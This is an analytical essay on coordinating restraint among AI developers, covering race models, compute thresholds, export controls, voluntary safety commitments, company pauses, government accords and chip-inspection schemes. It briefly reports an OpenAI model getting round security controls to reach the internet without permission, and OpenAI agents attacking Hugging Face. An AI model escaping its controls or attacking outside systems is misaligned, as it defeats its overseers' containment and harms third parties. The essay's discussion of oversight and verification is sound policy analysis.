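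Restraint by the leading developers can delay a dangerous level of AI capability only until the next developer catches up. Suppose five developers would reach that level in 12, 14, 15, 20 and 24 months. If the leader stops, the danger arrives two months later. If the first three stop, it arrives eight months later, when the fourth developer reaches that level. In November 2026 Amodei estimated that only a few months usually separate the leading American companies, and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to 12 months, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). On those figures, restraint by American companies alone would delay the danger by a year at most. The delay could be longer if Chinese developers advance partly by copying American methods, since they would then slow down too. Amodei does not rely on this and wants the United States to block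 shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, as InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports.

Others think rivalry makes restraint futile. President Trump rejected the slowdown by saying "whoever wins AI wins" (quoted in Alberto, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*), and he has cited the danger of China catching up as a reason for lighter rules. On this view, a rival will build the technology anyway, so holding back changes only who controls it. The argument is strong if the winner can control what it builds, but Yudkowsky and Soares argue that nobody can, in which case winning would be worth nothing.

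Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that slowing down is unnecessary. They expect AI to change society over decades because people and institutions adopt new technology slowly, and they think this leaves time to respond to problems. They would rather strengthen defences against misuse than confine AI to a few developers, which they think would be hard to enforce and would concentrate power. They disagree with Amodei largely about whether AI can become dangerous before the rest of society adopts it. Amodei says progress has been drastically faster since the summer of 2026, mainly because AI now helps to build its successors. That work happens inside the companies, so slow adoption elsewhere does little to restrain it.

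### Why competition makes developers less careful

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled the competition in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). In their model, N teams race to build the first very powerful AI:

1. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1.
3. The team with the highest c − s wins, because precautions slow a team down.
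4. The winner's AI is safe with probability s. Otherwise it causes a disaster for everybody.

A team receives 1 if it wins and its AI is safe, 1 − e if a rival wins and the rival's AI is safe, and 0 if there is a disaster. The number e, between 0 and 1, measures enmity, from teams not caring who wins at 0 to each team regarding a rival's success as being as bad as a disaster at 1.

Suppose first that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If all teams choose the same s, a team that lowers its safety by a small amount x raises its chance of winning by x/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth es to it. But it has a 1/N chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has made its own AI more dangerous by x. The gain and the loss balance when

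s = μ / (eN)

If this comes to more than 1, every team chooses full safety. Otherwise, doubling the number of teams halves the level of safety.

If every team knows the others' capabilities, the winner's safety depends on its lead over the second team. With a lead of Δ and enmity e between teams, the leader chooses a safety level of s = Δ/e, or full safety if Δ/e is more than 1. If the leader were any more cautious, the second team would do better to cut its own precautions and overtake. With a lead of 0.1 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is only 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80 per cent.

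The next table gives the average chance of disaster when μ is 1 and enmity is 0.5, calculated from these equations and from a similar one for teams that know only their own capability.

| Teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 10 | 80% | 83% | 82% |

In every column, risk rises with the number of teams. But if teams know only their own capability and enmity is below about 0.14, going from two teams to three makes disaster slightly less likely, because the winner of a larger field tends to be more capable and can be more cautious. Raising μ from 1 to 4 makes differences in skill matter more than cutting corners, and lowers the chance of disaster with ten teams to 20, 34 and 44 per cent in the three columns.

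In this model, each developer becomes more likely to breach the limit as rivals join, as happened in the weakest-link experiments. A rule that three developers keep may therefore fail among ten, even if the newcomers are no worse than the first three. The model also helps explain why companies with leads of only a few months find it hard to slow down.

It leaves out anything that might let teams trust one another, since they cannot inspect each other's precautions, sign a binding agreement or appeal to a government. It also assumes that safety always slows a team down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he thinks a reputation for safety can help a company compete. He describes a "race to the top" in which recruits tell other companies that they chose Anthropic for some responsible practice, and those companies soon take an interest in it. He admits that the strategy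 works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic draws others into a race on speed as well as a race on safety, which is a poor trade-off if even the best current safety practice is inadequate. Competition over reputation can plausibly raise average standards, but it puts no pressure on a developer that recruits from elsewhere or does not care about its reputation.

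### How many developers could exceed a limit

In early 2025, few companies could train the largest AI models. In the ChinaTalk interview *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition*, Amodei listed Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, perhaps Meta and Elon Musk's xAI, and now possibly the Chinese company DeepSeek. By June 2025, the research institute Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models, from about a dozen developers, that each took over 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train, roughly the scale of OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2023.

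*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Iyngkarun Kumar and Sam Manning, 2025) forecasts that there will be between 103 and 306 models trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations by the end of 2028. If developers continue to average two or three such models each, about 40 to 120 developers will have built them. Most of these developers would be well behind the leaders of 2028, who will be training models with more compute.

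Developers at the frontier may therefore remain few while many more become able to cross any fixed limit. The leaders spend more each year, which keeps most others from competing for the lead. But Amodei told ChinaTalk that the cost of training a model of a given quality falls roughly fourfold each year. At that rate, a model that costs $1 billion to train today will cost about $1 million in five years, which thousands of organisations could afford.

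Growth in the number of developers able to exceed a limit matters more than the starting number. Suppose 12 developers can exceed it today and each has a 1 per cent chance per year of doing so, independently of the others. If their number stays at 12, the chance that nobody exceeds the limit in five years is 0.55. If it doubles every year, the chance is 0.02. If it quadruples every year, the expected number of breaches over the five years is about 40. Maintaining a limit permanently therefore requires slowing the fall in costs as well as restraining the developers who can afford to exceed it now.

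Open-weight models make a limit harder to maintain. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, so anyone can download the model, alter it and remove its safeguards. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models, most of which have open weights, had trailed the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023. If a dangerous capability appears in a closed American model and an open-weight model matches it seven months later, a rule that binds every American company will have delayed the capability's spread by seven months. After that, the limit would have to bind everyone with the hardware to run the open model, since nobody can recall the copies.

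Counting who could build superintelligence is harder, since nobody knows what it would take. If it needs far more computing power than any existing model, the number who could (N) may be close to zero today. If somebody discovers a much more efficient method, N could jump before outsiders notice.

### How chips could keep the number small

The best reason to expect the number of developers to stay manageable for a while is that large training runs need a great many specialised chips. Nvidia's H100, introduced in 2022, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second in theory and perhaps 40 per cent of that in practice. A run of 10²⁶ operations would take about a month on 100,000 of these chips and about eight years on 1,000. Finishing within a year would require more than 7,000 chips, which would cost perhaps $200 million, not counting buildings and electricity.

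Few companies can make such chips. The Dutch company ASML alone supplies the machines that print the finest circuits, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes nearly all the leading AI chips. A government that controlled sales from a few factories could limit even developers who don't want to cooperate, so such control works more like a law or a physical limit than a norm. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that in November Amodei endorsed three American bills to tighten controls on chip exports, and that lawmakers were negotiating to include them in a defence bill that had to pass before the end of 2026.

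But the protection will not last by itself. Chips already sold will keep working for years, smugglers get some to banned buyers, and China is building its own chip industry. Better methods also reduce the number of chips a developer needs. Epoch AI has estimated that the computing power needed for a given level of performance falls about threefold a year. After five years at that rate, a developer with 400 chips could do what requires about 100,000 today. Any cap on computing power therefore has to fall over time or come with limits on research into better methods.

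Export controls also work against the cooperation that a limit would require. Alberto reports that the *Global Times*, a Chinese newspaper, called Amodei's first essay an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American dominance. A state that sees a limit as a way to keep it behind has less reason to join. Controls can gain time without China's consent, but they may make China less willing to agree to a limit when that time runs out.

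### What developers have promised

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 AI companies from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Each agreed to publish a framework that set thresholds for severe risks, and not to develop or deploy a model if the company could not keep its risks below those thresholds. As written, the commitments were close to the limit that advocates of restraint want, except that each company set its own thresholds.

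By the end of 2025, 12 of the 20 had published a framework. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Lily Stelling and colleagues, 2025) scored these frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent, and a company that combined the best practices from all 12 would have scored 52 per cent. The scores measure written policies, not whether companies followed them, though vague policies are difficult to violate. *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (Karnofsky, 2024) defended the vagueness as a reasonable way to begin, arguing that companies in a young field learn more by adopting imperfect commitments and revising them than by waiting for perfect ones.

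A developer can also remove a commitment by revising its policy. Anthropic had promised to pause development of more powerful models if it could not make them safe enough. In February 2026 it rewrote its policy, and according to Semafor it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The race model predicts this kind of policy, because in that model the leader's level of safety depends on its lead. When a rule is voluntary, a clean record can mean little, because a company that expects to break its promise can withdraw it first.

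The pledges that followed were mostly conditional on others. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical post on the software engineer's blog Tech Trenches, reports that in June Anthropic offered to slow down only if every rival did the same, and calls this "a pledge that never has to be kept". That is too dismissive, because people who follow norms usually comply on condition that others do, and rivals can learn from such an offer that their restraint would not be wasted. But the offer has no effect until someone can establish that every rival has complied.

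Employees have asked for a way to meet that condition. In the letter *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), 1,171 employees of leading AI companies observe that every company and country faces intense pressure not to slow down alone, and they ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the letter helps to establish common knowledge that coordination may be necessary. In Lewis's theory, common knowledge allows people to settle on a convention, so the letter is a sensible first step. However, the signatories asked for the option to slow down and did not promise to use it.

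By mid-July, the leaders of three of the largest companies (Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind) had each published a plan for regulation. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* that all three supported independent testing and an American-led body but disagreed about Washington's role. They and Musk endorsed a slower pace on 12 September.

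Even then, the leaders of AI companies did not all agree. ETV Bharat reported that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, pointing out that Meta had delayed a model on its own over safety concerns. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells chips to most of the other companies, also disagreed that a slowdown was needed. Musk's support was qualified. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he thought research was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding a model reduces misuse by customers but does not protect anyone from accidents inside the company, such as the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

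### Two companies that paused

OpenAI and Anthropic have each held back to their own detriment. In September, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models after one of them got round security controls and reached the internet without permission, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* OpenAI said the pause put it at a competitive disadvantage.

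On 30 November Anthropic announced that it had postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's security and alignment. It also introduced an experimental rule that for 14 days after training any new model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research that would make future models more capable. Amodei said no security incident had caused the delay, and he would extend it if Anthropic had not made enough progress by January.

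These decisions disprove the claim that no company will ever slow down under competition, but how much they disprove depends on how much the companies slowed down. *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) notes that Anthropic's smaller research projects continued, which will recover part of the lost time. The blog Tech Trenches adds that Anthropic released new models on 9 November, and that outsiders cannot check when training was due to begin or when it does. Anthropic also decides which research counts as safety work and so is exempt from the 14-day rule. The blog's author still believes some delay occurred, because Anthropic had disclosed one to investors in October and a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

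Rivals did not wait. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. It may have held back in ways that outsiders cannot see, but the two companies publicly known to have paused did so at different times and for their own reasons, while others continued. Evidence of a norm would be companies holding back because they expected the others to do so. OpenAI now says it wants common standards so that cautious companies do not lose out to less cautious ones, which is some evidence that it would comply with such a norm and that it does not believe one exists yet.

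### What governments have agreed to

In the White House accord of 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia agreed to four layers of oversight: internal controls, an internal team to check them, an external auditor, and an independent committee of the board. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord is not legally enforceable, although Trump called it "morally binding". According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it also appoints no common auditor and prescribes no single testing method, so two companies could satisfy it with very different standards until the signatories agree on common ones.

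Not every developer that could do harm has signed the accord. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* names Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon among those who attended the meeting but did not sign. No Chinese or European developer signed either. The accord can still be useful, since auditors who work with six large companies could develop methods that a later law makes compulsory.

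Talks between the United States and China have gone less far. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in September, the two governments agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents and to hold further talks on AI. A hotline can prevent one side from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it does not oblige either side to refrain from anything.

On 30 November, eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind again asked for limits, within hours of one another. Hassabis supported the British prime minister's call for a global pact under which humans would always control AI. Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed a ceiling on how far AI may exceed human abilities, to be raised in steps as companies prove that their safeguards work. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that by then there were "no new laws, no real enforcement".

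Amodei's new proposals would have Congress require risk assessments, independent audits and evaluators inside companies, and let the authorities block training or release above certain thresholds. Companies would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a substantially more capable model to develop the next. He says, "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law." According to InfoCom, he also argues that one company abandoning its voluntary commitments would be enough to endanger the public. He therefore now treats compliance among American companies as a weakest-link problem, even though he seeks only a delay.

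Competition law gives companies another reason to want legislation. If rivals agree among themselves to slow down, a court may treat them as a cartel. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be lawful, according to UA.News. Legislation has largely stalled under the Republicans, but Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects that this could change when Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027, despite likely resistance from the White House. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go further than Amodei and have a bill to ban superintelligence permanently.

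An American law could bind every developer in the United States, including those that never signed an agreement. The government can act quickly, as it did in June when the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models. The department lifted the restriction within weeks, after informal negotiations. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, cite this as an example of makeshift regulation and would prefer a new agency with clear legal powers. The episode shows that a government that wants to restrain an unwilling company can do so, but it doesn't show how to bind developers abroad.

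### Replacing trust with verification

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which MIRI's researchers published in November 2025, is the most detailed plan for a worldwide limit. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states. Training with more than 10²⁴ operations would be illegal, and anyone training with between 10²² and 10²⁴ would have to submit to monitoring. Owners of more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, would have to keep them in registered facilities that inspectors could visit. The agreement would also forbid research that advances towards superintelligence or makes violations harder to detect.

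Sixteen H100s would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations, so a group too small to have to register could not quickly exceed the cap. The ban on research is the most intrusive part of the plan, but without it the cap would soon become ineffective. If methods improved threefold a year, then after five years 10²⁴ operations would achieve as much as about 2.4 × 10²⁶ did at the start.

Yonadav Shavit described how inspectors might check what registered chips are doing in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Each chip would occasionally record a digital fingerprint of the model it was training, and the developer would keep a full log of its training runs. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips and confirm that the fingerprints matched runs in the log, repeating short stretches of training where necessary. Because a fingerprint does not reveal the weights, inspectors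 could verify the log without taking a copy of the model.

Sampling works well against large violations. If a forbidden run uses 1 per cent of a country's registered chips, inspectors who examine 300 chips at random have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one used in the run. If the run uses 0.01 per cent, they must examine about 30,000 for the same chance. Inspectors cannot sample unregistered chips, so the plan depends on tracing chips from the factory and locating those sold before the plan began.

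The method must also leave enough time to respond. A state that expelled the inspectors and seized 100,000 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in about a month. MIRI's plan allows the coalition to answer violations with measures that escalate from sanctions to the use of force, but a month is little time to agree on any of them. Moving chips to places that no single state controls, or building them to stop working without regular authorisation, would give more warning. Few states would accept either while their economies and armed forces depend on those chips.

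MIRI concedes that the political will for such an agreement does not exist. It fairly describes its plan as only technically sufficient if states adopted it, and says that changes in how developers build AI could weaken it. The secret Soviet biological weapons programme suggests that the plan's emphasis on inspection is right.

Embedded evaluators are a more modest form of verification. They are outside experts, from groups such as METR, who have continuing access to a company, much as an employee does. They check whether the company follows its stated practices, report incidents, and assess the training process as well as the finished model. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators, and OpenAI has promised to do the same. If the evaluators reported publicly, each company could learn whether its rivals were keeping their promises, which it would need to know to carry out a conditional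 pledge.

Amodei takes bank supervision as his model because some supervisors work inside the banks they oversee. But before Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, its supervisors had identified serious weaknesses and, by the Federal Reserve's own account, did not act forcefully enough. An evaluator who finds a problem needs somebody with the power to stop it. At present the company's own management holds that power, and a developer that intends to break a rule can refuse to let evaluators in.

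### Measurement, secrecy and concentrated power

A limit on capability requires a way to measure it. In Business Standard's *Cyber experts question Anthropic CEO Amodei's proposals for AI regulation*, Pankit Desai, head of the security company Sequretek, objects that nobody can enforce thresholds until they exist. He points out that Amodei himself describes the measures for blocking dangerous models as still in development. OpenAI has suggested tracking how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text and has promised to publish its results. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that laboratories calculate this differently, which makes comparison difficult. Regulators can count chips and operations more easily, so MIRI chose them, but neither directly shows what a model can do.

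Publishing capabilities might also make the race more dangerous. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the race is safest when capabilities are unknown, because teams that discover they are close behind a leader have a reason to cut corners. Evaluators would do less harm if they disclosed only whether a company had taken the required precautions, not how advanced its models were. But the two are hard to separate when the required precautions depend on capability.

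Companies and governments also have secrets they will not want inspectors to see. An evaluator with an employee's access could leak valuable methods, and a chip inspector might learn about military projects. Fingerprints and similar techniques reduce the problem but are largely untested against a state trying to deceive inspectors. An agreement that exempted military facilities would be easier to negotiate, but any government could then use those facilities for the projects the limit was meant to prevent.

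David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture", meaning that it wants rules only large companies can afford to follow. Amodei answers that the rules should apply only to companies at or near the frontier, though he leaves it to regulators to say where that begins. Exempting small developers protects competition, but it also means that the limit does not bind every developer. If costs keep falling, a developer that is exempt today may be able to cross a dangerous threshold in a few years.

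*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) agrees that an unrestrained race is likely to end badly but objects to letting the companies that are winning it set the pace. In October Anthropic confirmed that it had drafted a bill under which the Commerce Department could ask a judge to block a release that posed an imminent risk of at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks* (Neely, 2026) welcomes a test that courts can enforce but warns that regulated companies tend to set standards they can meet. The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts that regulatory capture explains the present debate, because capture usually happens slowly and out of sight, whereas this debate is public and most voters distrust the industry. Public attention may weaken the companies' influence over the main rules, but the public is less likely to notice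 the definitions and exemptions.

Letting governments decide shifts the danger to the regulator. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, calls the regulator the single point of failure in Amodei's plan, because nothing ensures that officials with the power to stop everyone else's AI will use that power well. A worldwide authority would have even more power, and whoever controlled it could ban others from building superintelligence while secretly building it themselves.

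Moving the decision from companies to governments reduces the number of parties that must show restraint. If 12 developers each have a 1 per cent chance per year of exceeding a limit, the chance that none does in ten years is 0.30. If the American and Chinese governments reliably control every developer, and each has the same 1 per cent chance per year of giving way, the figure is 0.82. The improvement could disappear if governments are more likely to give way than companies. They might be, because a government that believed superintelligence would settle its rivalry with another state would have a stronger motive to build it than any company has. It would also have no higher authority to stop it.
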